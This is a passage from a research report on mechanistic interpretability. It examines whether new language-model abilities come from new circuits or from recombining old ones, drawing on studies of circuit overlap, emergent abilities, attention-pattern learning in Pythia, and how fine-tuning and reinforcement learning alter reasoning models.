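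In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of the heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Every task may need the MLP blocks for general purposes. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks store knowledge, convert tokens into a useful form and adjust information about position. Even if a circuit for writing phishing emails shared all 17 components with a circuit for addition, we couldn't learn from that overlap how the model writes the emails.

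Two tasks can also share a block without using the same neurons in it. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If training gave 50 of them a new function, the block would still count as one shared component, so the measured overlap would not change.

Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the model's accuracy on sums and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other tasks, ablating the components outside the shared core hurt accuracy elsewhere about as much as on the task itself, or more.

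EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, while the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Much of the 0.56 may therefore reflect which components EAP-IG tends to select.

### Neurons and features

The neuron-level circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the easy and hard science questions. Ablating a task's own circuit usually damaged performance on it far more than ablating another task's circuit. The low overlap does not show that each task has its own machinery, because even within a task, only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and the same reasoning would imply separate machinery for almost every sum.

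A more plausible explanation is that different inputs to the same task depend on different neurons. Li and Subramani found signs of this when they repeated the name task in Gemma 2 2B with learned features as the units. They ablated the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they ablated each example's most important features, the correct name became far less probable. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ between examples.

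For addition, reuse within the task rose from 4% for neurons to 41% for learned features. Lindsey and colleagues had already found addition features with several uses in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature in their attribution graphs, for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one citation, for example, the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, which it could do by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume.

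A shared feature for adding 6 and 9 is better evidence for recombination than a shared MLP block. A general-purpose block might be useful for almost any text, but this feature is useful only where the model has such a sum to do. The evidence also comes from a commercial model. However, arithmetic is unusually easy to divide into reusable steps, and we don't know whether the same is true of persuasion.

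### Circuits for editing strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied tasks that are related by design. They trained a model with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols in ten ways, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They then searched for the individual activations that each operation needed. The circuits contained between 13% and 39% of the model's activations, so the overlap expected by chance is higher than 0.05 and differs from pair to pair. The table compares some of their results with the earlier ones, using the formula above for the chance levels.

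| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Names and colours, GPT-2 Medium, heads only | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Two different tasks, five open models, EAP-IG components | 0.56 | about 0.05 |
| Same task, five open models, EAP-IG and RelP components | 0.23 | about 0.05 |
| Reversing a string and swapping its ends | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Copying a string and writing it twice | 0.27 | 0.09 |
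| Joining two strings in order and in reverse order | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Circuits for similar operations generally had more activations in common, but overlap was a poor predictor of what a circuit could do. The circuits for reversing and swapping had an overlap index of 0.42, yet the reversing circuit got only 1% of swaps right, and the swapping circuit got 27% of reversals right. The circuit for writing a string twice had a lower overlap index with the copying circuit, 0.27, but it copied correctly 90% of the time.

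Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits. One pair combined the circuit for writing a string twice with the circuit for reversing it. The two circuits scored 6% and 0% respectively on the "echo" operation, which repeats only the last symbol, but the merged circuit scored 78%.

The full model had already learned to echo perfectly, so this result doesn't show that two old abilities combined to make a new one. Half of the activations in its echo circuit were also in the circuit for writing a string twice, and nearly half were in the reversing circuit. The merged circuit may have worked because it contained most of the original echo circuit. To test recombination properly, we would have to merge the circuits in a model that had never learned to echo.

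### Circuits differ between models and between inputs

Two models can do the same task with different kinds of attention head. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three open models (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE), each with about a billion active parameters. The four tasks were the name task, completing a span of years, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in. For each task, Xu selected heads by what they attended to, ablated them, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

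Ablating the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy on the name task by 82 percentage points, but raised OLMo's by 6 points and OLMoE's by 26. OLMo depended most on inhibition heads for this task, and OLMoE on mover heads. Across the 12 combinations of task and model, Xu found no two with the same main cause and a comparable effect. That judgment is slightly strict, since previous-token heads were the main cause in both OLMo and OLMoE on the city task, where ablating them lowered accuracy by 32 and 38 points. Tasks also shared some components within a single model, as previous-token heads had the largest effect in OLMoE on three of the four tasks.

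A successor model trained from scratch might therefore use different kinds of attention heads even for an old task. This is another reason not to infer new functions from an unfamiliar circuit.

Circuits also vary within one model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a model's circuits for copying rare and common words differed but worked in much the same way. Even repeated searches with equally common words gave different circuits. To check that they could detect a real difference in mechanism, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their tests correctly showed that these models used different components and computations for the two rules. They also warn about counting whole components, because a circuit's apparent accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points if a test keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components rather than only the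 connections the search selected.

### Are neurons the right unit?

On the standard view, which Turner and colleagues accept, each neuron contributes to several features. Two tasks could therefore use the same neuron for unrelated reasons, so overlap in neurons doesn't by itself show that the tasks share a function.

Cammarata disputes this view. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B in October 2026, he considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these "poles" had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic similarly found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

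Part of the improvement over earlier results comes from better tools. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi cautions that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. Nanda objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the example neurons still look to him as if they have more than one meaning.

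How strictly we define a neuron's job also affects whether a capability counts as new. Cammarata thinks neurons acquire related offshoots during training, and gives the example of one that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". If a neuron that responds to urgency in shop adverts later also starts responding to warnings about bank accounts, only its trigger has changed under a loose definition, but it has a new function under a strict one.

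Using learned features instead of neurons doesn't avoid the problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned features. In Li and Subramani's comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the average specificity gap was also nearly the same, at 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

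Even if every neuron had one job, two sums could use mostly different neurons. Counting shared neurons would miss what the sums have in common. It would make more sense to group neurons by function, for example all those that help add final digits, and ask whether two tasks use the same groups. The result would depend on how broad we made the groups.

### From existing tasks to a new one

Even if we solved these problems and found that a model's existing tasks shared 78% of their functions, a new task could still depend on a new part. In the colour task, only three of the circuit's 28 heads were content-gatherer heads. But when Merullo and colleagues blocked these three from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to other heads in those layers left accuracy at about 50%. Similarly, a phishing circuit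 might share nearly all its heads with the circuit for ordinary business emails and still depend on one new feature, such as one that tracks the reader's doubts.

The overlap between tasks in a finished model also doesn't show when the shared parts formed. It would be 0.78 whether the mover heads formed before GPT-2 Medium could do either task or while it was learning both.

The tasks tested so far are also very different from writing phishing emails. Li and Subramani tested six tasks, all with short answers, on models with at most 4 billion parameters. They note that results might differ for multi-step tasks, tasks that involve writing text, and larger models. Writing a convincing email requires many choices over hundreds of tokens, and the circuit for one choice need not resemble the circuit for the next.

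Overlap still helps predict the side effects of ablation. If a phishing circuit consists mostly of MLP blocks that every task needs, ablating it will impair the model on every task, whether or not the circuit also contains something new. To support the recombination explanation, we would need to find shared parts with narrow functions, like the addition features, and show that they had those functions before the model could write effective phishing emails.

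## Why an ability can appear suddenly

Researchers can't tell from a finished model when its parts formed, so they also study how abilities develop during training, or from smaller models to larger ones. Some abilities stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. A sharp rise has at least three possible explanations, with different implications for circuits, so it doesn't by itself show that a new part has just formed.

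| Explanation | What happens inside the model | What it implies about circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule hides gradual progress | Nothing changes abruptly | Old parts may be getting stronger, or new parts may be growing slowly |
| Gradual skills multiply | Several skills improve slowly, and the task needs all of them | Old parts may be enough, provided that they feed one another |
| The model abruptly learns something it lacked | A component or connection forms in a short stretch of training | There is a new part or a new connection, depending on what was missing |

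### Scoring rules that hide progress

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability and concluded from it that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the sharp rises in scores came from the researchers' choice of metric, while the models improved smoothly.

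Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer, that each digit is one token, and that a model gets a point only if all five digits are right. Schaeffer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a model's loss (its prediction error per token) follows a power law in its number of parameters, *N*:

loss = (*N* / *c*)^*α*, where *α* is negative

probability that one token is right: *p* = e^(−loss)

probability that all *L* tokens are right ≈ *p*^*L*

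expected number of wrong tokens ≈ *L* × (1 − *p*)

The table applies these formulas to an invented family of models whose loss halves whenever the number of parameters grows tenfold.

| Parameters | Loss per token | *p* | All five digits right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.6 | 0.55 | 5% | 2.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.3 | 0.74 | 22% | 1.3 |
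| 100 billion | 0.15 | 0.86 | 47% | 0.7 |

On a test of 100 sums, the smallest model would probably score zero. It would seem unable to add, even though it gets each digit right three times as often as it would by guessing.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition rose sharply with size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some of the multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps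 disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

This argument removes one reason to believe in an abrupt internal change, but it doesn't rule out new circuits. A circuit for carrying digits might develop slowly as models grow from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, and the number of wrong digits would fall smoothly as it did.

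Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on MMLU and C-Eval, two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions used as tests. Performance improved markedly only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold, whether measured by accuracy, Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length, jumped during the same short stretch of a small transformer's training, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty, so more lenient scoring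 would not reveal a hidden solution in a transformer with too few.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all of them, and that it is still an open question which of the others reflect real changes in mechanism.

### Gradual skills that multiply

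The formula *p*^*L* can also be applied to the skills that a task requires instead of the tokens of an answer. If a task needs *k* independent skills and each works with probability *p*, the model succeeds with probability *p*^*k*. With six skills, the probability of success is 0.12 at *p* = 0.7, 0.53 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.89 at *p* = 0.98. The model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding without a dramatic improvement in any single skill.

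Tasks in which every step must succeed follow the same mathematics as exact-match scoring, but here the jump need not be an artefact, because all-or-nothing scoring reflects the task itself. If a software exploit fails at its last step, the attacker gets nothing, even if a test would give partial credit for the first five steps.

When a task needs *k* skills and each works with probability *p* close to 1, the chance of failure is roughly *k* × (1 − *p*). Halving the error rate of each skill therefore lets a model combine about twice as many skills at the same success rate. Six skills at 0.98 and twelve at 0.99 both succeed about 89% of the time.

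All this assumes that the skills fail independently, which is rarely true. If we know only that each of six skills works with probability *p*, the success rate could lie anywhere in a range:

| *p* for each skill | Lowest possible success | Independent skills | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The highest figures apply when all six skills fail on the same cases, for example whenever the text is in a language the model knows badly. The success rate on the task is then *p*, so it rises no more sharply than any one skill does. The lowest figures apply when the failures overlap as little as possible, in which case the success rate rises even more steeply than the formula predicts.

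Skills can also compensate for one another. If any five of the six independent skills were enough, the success rate at *p* = 0.7 would be 0.42 instead of 0.12. Skills can also improve at different times. If all six are needed, five already work 98% of the time, and the sixth improves from 10% to 98%, the success rate rises from 0.09 to 0.89, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of adding a missing part.

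A more serious problem is that a skill may work alone but not in combination. Khandelwal and Pavlick's models, for example, often failed at two-step questions even when they could do both steps separately. The formula therefore needs another factor:

success = probability that the skills connect × *p*^*k*

If the first factor is zero, better skills make no difference. A jump in that factor would be a new connection, which counts as recombination. But it would not be the gradual process the multiplication argument describes.

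Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested the argument on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. In the basic set-up, the training data covered four of the eight combinations, which were a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property. To draw a small blue triangle, which was not in the data, a model had to change two properties of the nearest example it had seen.

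Okawa and colleagues found that an image model's ability to produce new combinations of properties appeared suddenly, and they attribute this to the ability's dependence on several simpler ones at once. The model first memorised its training images, then learned the unseen combinations that were one change away from them, and later the combination that was two changes away. When the researchers made a property rare in the training data, the model needed considerably more training to combine it with others.

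However, accuracy in this experiment was the product of three probabilities, from separate classifiers for shape, colour and size, so a multiplicative curve is partly built into the measurement. If each probability rises from 0.5, which is guessing, to 0.95, the product rises from 0.13 to 0.86. Multiplying is a fair way to score an image that must be right in all three respects, but it can't show that the network itself combines three separate abilities. The classifiers also scored only the finished images, so their results don't show which parts of the network changed.

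*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) presents a mathematical theory in which each piece of text is treated as the product of a random set of skills, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. A model's competence at a skill is the share of multiple-choice questions it answers correctly about texts that need that skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is the same share for texts that need all of them.

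The theory takes the scaling laws as given rather than modeling training. These laws divide a model's loss into a part that remains at any scale, because text is inherently unpredictable, and an excess that shrinks with scale. On the figures Arora and Goyal use, increasing the parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess. They assume that the excess closely tracks the model's mistakes on the questions, so the mistakes roughly halve too.

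From this they prove that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. This is consistent with *p*^*k* when competence is high, because the failure rate for six skills is then about six times the failure rate for one. Both rates halve when the model grows tenfold.

Arora and Goyal also argue that models must handle combinations they have never seen. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, far more than a training corpus could cover. A model that is competent at even 10% of these sets can't have learned each one from examples. This is a good argument against memorisation if text draws on skills at random. It provides little evidence about circuits, because Arora and Goyal don't specify how the model combines the skills internally.

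Their theory also doesn't predict sharp jumps. They prefer the term "slow emergence", since performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) notes that theories which attach skills directly to texts can fail to predict sharp jumps. In its own theory, advanced skills are built from concepts and more basic skills, and a model can do a combined task only if a chain of links joins every pair of skills involved. This produces a sharp transition, because a large connected cluster forms abruptly in a random network once there are enough links, even if the links accumulate one at a time. If real models behave like this, an ability could appear suddenly through recombination alone.

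### Learning where to look

The remaining explanation is that the model really learns something abruptly. If so, we might expect luck to matter, since a model could learn the missing piece early in training, late or never.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that random variation between training runs can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. They trained small transformers to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss. As the models grew, the share of successful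 runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sharp threshold even though the chance of success rose gradually.

They found the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained the whole model on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different random seeds. When 10% of the data was MMLU questions, one group of runs stayed near 0% accuracy and the other reached at least 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four answers. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model's score on a knowledge test can therefore jump because of a much narrower change than the test's subject suggests.

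In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model at such a jump. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints per training run. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

They had four tasks, each consisting of one prompt with one correct next token:

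- **Copying:** the prompt gives a string of numbers and then repeats all but the last one.
- **Repetition:** a word that the tokeniser splits in two, such as "atten" and "tion", appears once, and then its first half appears again.
- **Pattern completion:** the model continues a numbered list.
- **The name task:** the model has to say who received the object, as in Merullo and colleagues' experiment.

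Baherwani and colleagues counted a training run as having the capability if the correct token was the most probable answer at the final checkpoint. They then looked for the point of emergence, the first checkpoint where the correct token was the most probable answer. They found that models didn't lose the capability once they had it, so they could use binary search, which needs about eight checkpoints instead of 154. They tested the middle checkpoint, discarded the half of the run that couldn't contain the change, and repeated this until two neighbouring checkpoints remained.

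Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, depending on the random seed, but all ten runs learned to at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned earlier on average. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then quickly rose to about 0.6. Because this probability is a continuous measure, a scoring threshold can't explain the jump.

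The main experiment compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. An attention head's output is *SV*, where *S* contains the attention scores, which set how much the head takes from each position, and *V* contains the information available there. Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and patched only the scores:

1. They took the scores *S*′ of one head from the later checkpoint.
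2. They ran the earlier checkpoint with *S*′*V* as that head's output, keeping its own *V* and all its other parameters.
3. They measured how much more probable the correct token became, and repeated this for every head.
4. They set aside the heads that had merely begun to pay more attention to the first token of the text, which many heads do by default.
5. They patched the scores of up to 16 of the most influential remaining heads at once.

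This patching recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the two heads of an induction circuit. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), Baherwani's own summary, reports that patching these two heads was enough for most of the gain. In the name task, one head attended mainly to the wrong name, "John", before the jump and mainly to "Mary" after it.

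### Why attention patterns are hard to find

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks that have one. In the linear map task, the model is given 16 random bits and must output another 16. Each output bit depends on three input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A model that looks at only two of the three does no better than guessing, so partial progress barely improves its score.

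A one-layer transformer learned this task in jumps, one output bit at a time. At one of the jumps, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the correct bits. When researchers pushed the attention scores towards the correct pattern from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

The difficulty depended on the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. For eight of 16 bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the push, but finished in under 1,000 with it. With 32 input bits, models almost always failed unless each output depended on only one bit or on all of them.

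In the other task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, by a rule the model had to infer from context. Longer rows delayed the start of learning, and with 512 cells no model made progress within 10,000 steps. Pushing attention towards those three cells shortened the initial plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

These results suggest that training is a search for attention patterns, and each head is a separate chance of finding one. More heads helped on both tasks, and on the linear map task a model with 128 tiny heads learned quickly. This would explain why larger models, which have more heads, acquire abilities earlier and more reliably.

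### A new pattern that uses old machinery

The patching experiment supports the view that sudden abilities combine something new with machinery that already existed. The new part was the attention pattern, since the earlier checkpoint's heads attended to the wrong places. Once they attended to the right places, the information there and the checkpoint's own later layers were enough to produce most of the improvement. So most of the machinery for the task was present before the model could do it. This report counts a new attention pattern that brings existing information to an existing part as a new connection.

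The attention pattern may still depend on a new part, since the model has to compute where a head attends. To copy a number, the head has to make the same kind of match as an induction head. The patch supplies the later checkpoint's result, so it works equally well whether that checkpoint only connected parts the earlier model already had or used a new matching mechanism.

The patch shows only that the remaining machinery was already present one checkpoint before the jump. Except early in training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the machinery could have developed not long before the jump. Patching the same patterns into much earlier checkpoints would show how long it had been there. The spacing also makes it hard to tell how abrupt the jump was, because a rise spread over 2 billion tokens could look instantaneous.

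Another limitation is that Baherwani and colleagues chose the most influential heads on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery. They did check whether the heads were specific to that prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for different copying prompts overlapped partly but were far from identical, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, against 0.05 for random sets.

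The model also began to succeed on different copying prompts at different times in the same training run. The researchers speculate that separate circuits may control when a model copies and how it copies, and that the model may gradually learn when to copy, prompt by prompt. If so, some sudden gains would come from a change in when the model uses a copying circuit that already worked.

There is some evidence that models can reuse attention patterns learned from quite different material. Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained 160-million-parameter models on formal languages or cellular automata before training them on ordinary text. The repetition ability then tended to appear earlier, but pattern completion did not consistently do so, and they used only four seeds. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether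 more sophisticated abilities in larger models depend on attention in the same way.

### Circuits that grow and move

Other researchers have followed circuits through all of pretraining and found more gradual change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found circuits for four simple tasks at checkpoints spread over 300 billion training tokens, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the name task, the heads that copy the right name formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, during or just before the improvement in performance. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the heads caused the improvement.

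Some heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday" to "Friday", faded near the end of training, just as a different head began doing the same thing. Performance remained stable, and so did the main steps of the method for the name task. A head that suddenly acquires a function late in training may therefore be replacing another head that is losing it, and the model may gain no ability from the change.

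Tigges, Hanna and colleagues also found that beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Baherwani and colleagues' largest model had 410 million parameters, so their finding that larger models learn earlier may not hold far above that size, at least for tasks this simple.

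Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied how models track the role a word plays in an event. After "The courier delivered the package to the", a model should predict a destination such as "office", but after "with the" it should predict a means such as "truck". For the four roles they report in most detail, they followed the circuits through the training of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The size of the circuits and the density of their connections changed fairly smoothly, and they conclude that the circuits formed by gradual refinement, with no sudden transition.

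That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They looked for a breakpoint in how concentrated each circuit was and couldn't locate one, but that doesn't show there was none. For the circuit that handles time, the breakpoint could have been anywhere from step 128 to step 114,000, out of 143,000. For the circuit that handles instruments, the best estimate lies outside its own confidence interval. The circuits may well have grown gradually, but the model's reliance on them did not change as smoothly. Their measure of how well a circuit did the task alone rose and fell sharply while the circuit's structure changed smoothly.

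They also report that larger models reuse similar components but connect them differently. Between pairs of models, 24% to 51% of the important components overlapped, but only 11% to 17% of the connections did. This may not be direct evidence for recombination, because they identify a component by its type, layer and number, and components that match in these ways need not have the same function in models trained separately.

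Fast and slow changes can occur in the same circuit. Kendiukhov describes research in which models learning new facts quickly form a rough circuit, which training then improves over a much longer period without greatly changing its structure. New facts related to what the model already knows enter its circuits more efficiently than entirely unfamiliar ones.

### Sudden abilities from slowly built parts

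The clearest case of a slow change with a sudden effect is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. In one well-studied example, the network learns addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Its accuracy on new sums stays near chance for a long time, then rises sharply. Barez and colleagues explain that throughout this plateau the network is building a general method based on trigonometric identities, while still relying on its memorised answers. Accuracy jumps when the general method takes over and training removes the memorised answers. The circuit for the general method is plausibly a new part compared with the network at the start of the plateau, but it grew gradually and was largely complete before the jump.

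On the name task in Pythia, performance jumped within one interval between checkpoints, yet patching a few attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the gain. This means that much of the machinery already existed before the jump. The theory of linked skills even allows an ability to appear suddenly with no new parts at all. According to Barez and colleagues, many heads in Singh and colleagues' controlled experiments developed induction-like behaviour gradually, but their combined effect was still abrupt.

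A gradual rise isn't evidence for recombination either, because a new part can become accurate slowly, and the ability that depends on it will then improve slowly too. Krakauer and colleagues make a similar point about other sciences, where a new form of organisation can count as emergent even if it appears gradually.

If a model suddenly began to write phishing emails that people act on, we could not tell from the suddenness alone whether it had gained a new circuit.

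## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add

The sharp rises in the Pythia models happened during pretraining, but developers train most models further before releasing them, and much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from this later stage. Later training could build new parts, connect parts that pretraining left unconnected, or only make the model more likely to use a skill it already had. In the last case, the base model would already contain everything the capability needs, and someone with access to that model might be able to bring the capability out with little effort.

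Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on examples that a stronger model wrote. In rejection fine-tuning, the model attempts many problems, and researchers train it on the attempts that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer or tests the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely and usually makes failed ones less likely.

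### Early evidence that fine-tuning reuses circuits

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small transformers on artificial tasks whose solutions they knew. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying abilities. It usually added a "wrapper", a thin transformation on top of an existing ability, which could make the ability seem to have disappeared. A few steps of further training on a relevant task brought the ability back.

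Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a larger model, Llama with 7 billion parameters. Their prompts listed which object was in which box and then asked what one of the boxes contained. Much the same circuit did this task in the base model and in its fine-tuned versions, including one fine-tuned on arithmetic. The fine-tuned models did better mainly because the circuit handled information about the right object's position more accurately, so fine-tuning strengthened existing parts. However, the base model could already do the task fairly well, so we can learn little from this result about training on tasks a base model cannot do.

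### What reasoning models gain

Reasoning models are a harder test because they do so much better than their base models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the improvement from two ingredients. They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's answers, by their activations, into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind they then learned a vector, a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the base model's activations to push it towards that kind of step. (They preferred this to comparing the two models feature by feature, because they expected the difference to lie in how a model coordinates whole steps.)

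The resulting hybrid writes an answer as follows:

1. The base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the kind of step that is due.
3. The hybrid adds the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

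If a base model solved 40% of a set of problems and the reasoning model 80%, a hybrid that solved 70% would have recovered three quarters of the gap. The table gives average results on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Later training | Reasoning models | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | Four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | about 76% |
| Distillation | Four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | about 11% |
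| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | QwQ-32B | about 20% |

For the models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrid needed to steer 5% to 12% of tokens. A handful of fixed vectors cannot contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base model must have done most of the problem-solving. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, which would be a change in what triggers those steps.

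The experiment does not show how the reasoning model detects when a step is needed. The hybrid gets this timing from the reasoning model, which has to run alongside the base model throughout. The reasoning model may use old features to detect the need for a step, such as one for an implausible result. But it may also have a new detector, which would be a new part even if everything it triggers is old.

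The low figure for distillation is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation installs new mechanisms, but they showed only that their vectors could not reproduce what the distilled models had learned. A distilled model also picks up its teacher's phrasing and habits, which a few vectors might fail to capture even if the underlying steps were already in the base model. The size of the base model matters too, since recovery was essentially zero for the two smallest distilled models and 15% to 20% for the two largest.

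A related experiment in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding a vector computed from the base model's activations to the reasoning model's activations reliably made the reasoning model backtrack. Neither that vector nor one computed from the reasoning model made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something relevant, perhaps a more abstract concept such as doubt, but did not use it to start backtracking. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning connected this representation to existing machinery for backtracking, although the machinery could itself be new.

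In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found attention heads that seem to appear during later training. They extracted circuits before and after training with EAP-IG, one of the estimators that Li and Subramani tested, and called a head emergent if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's. After distillation, the circuit kept about two-thirds of the base model's heads and all its MLP blocks, and gained a substantial number of emergent heads. Supervised fine-tuning added many heads, about half of them within 100 training steps, and most of them stayed. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, added relatively few, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell.

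An emergent head in this sense is not necessarily new, since the base model may have used the same head for the same job on other prompts. The comparison is also weakened because the two circuits came from different text. To find each circuit, Park and colleagues contrasted an answer in that model's own style with one in the other model's style. A head could therefore count as emergent because it helps produce the chatty opening typical of a reasoning model, even if it does nothing to solve the problem.

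Their ablations were inconclusive. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, switching off some of the emergent heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a loss of one question out of 30. The same ablation lowered the 2025 score by three questions. In the 7-billion-parameter version, ablation raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

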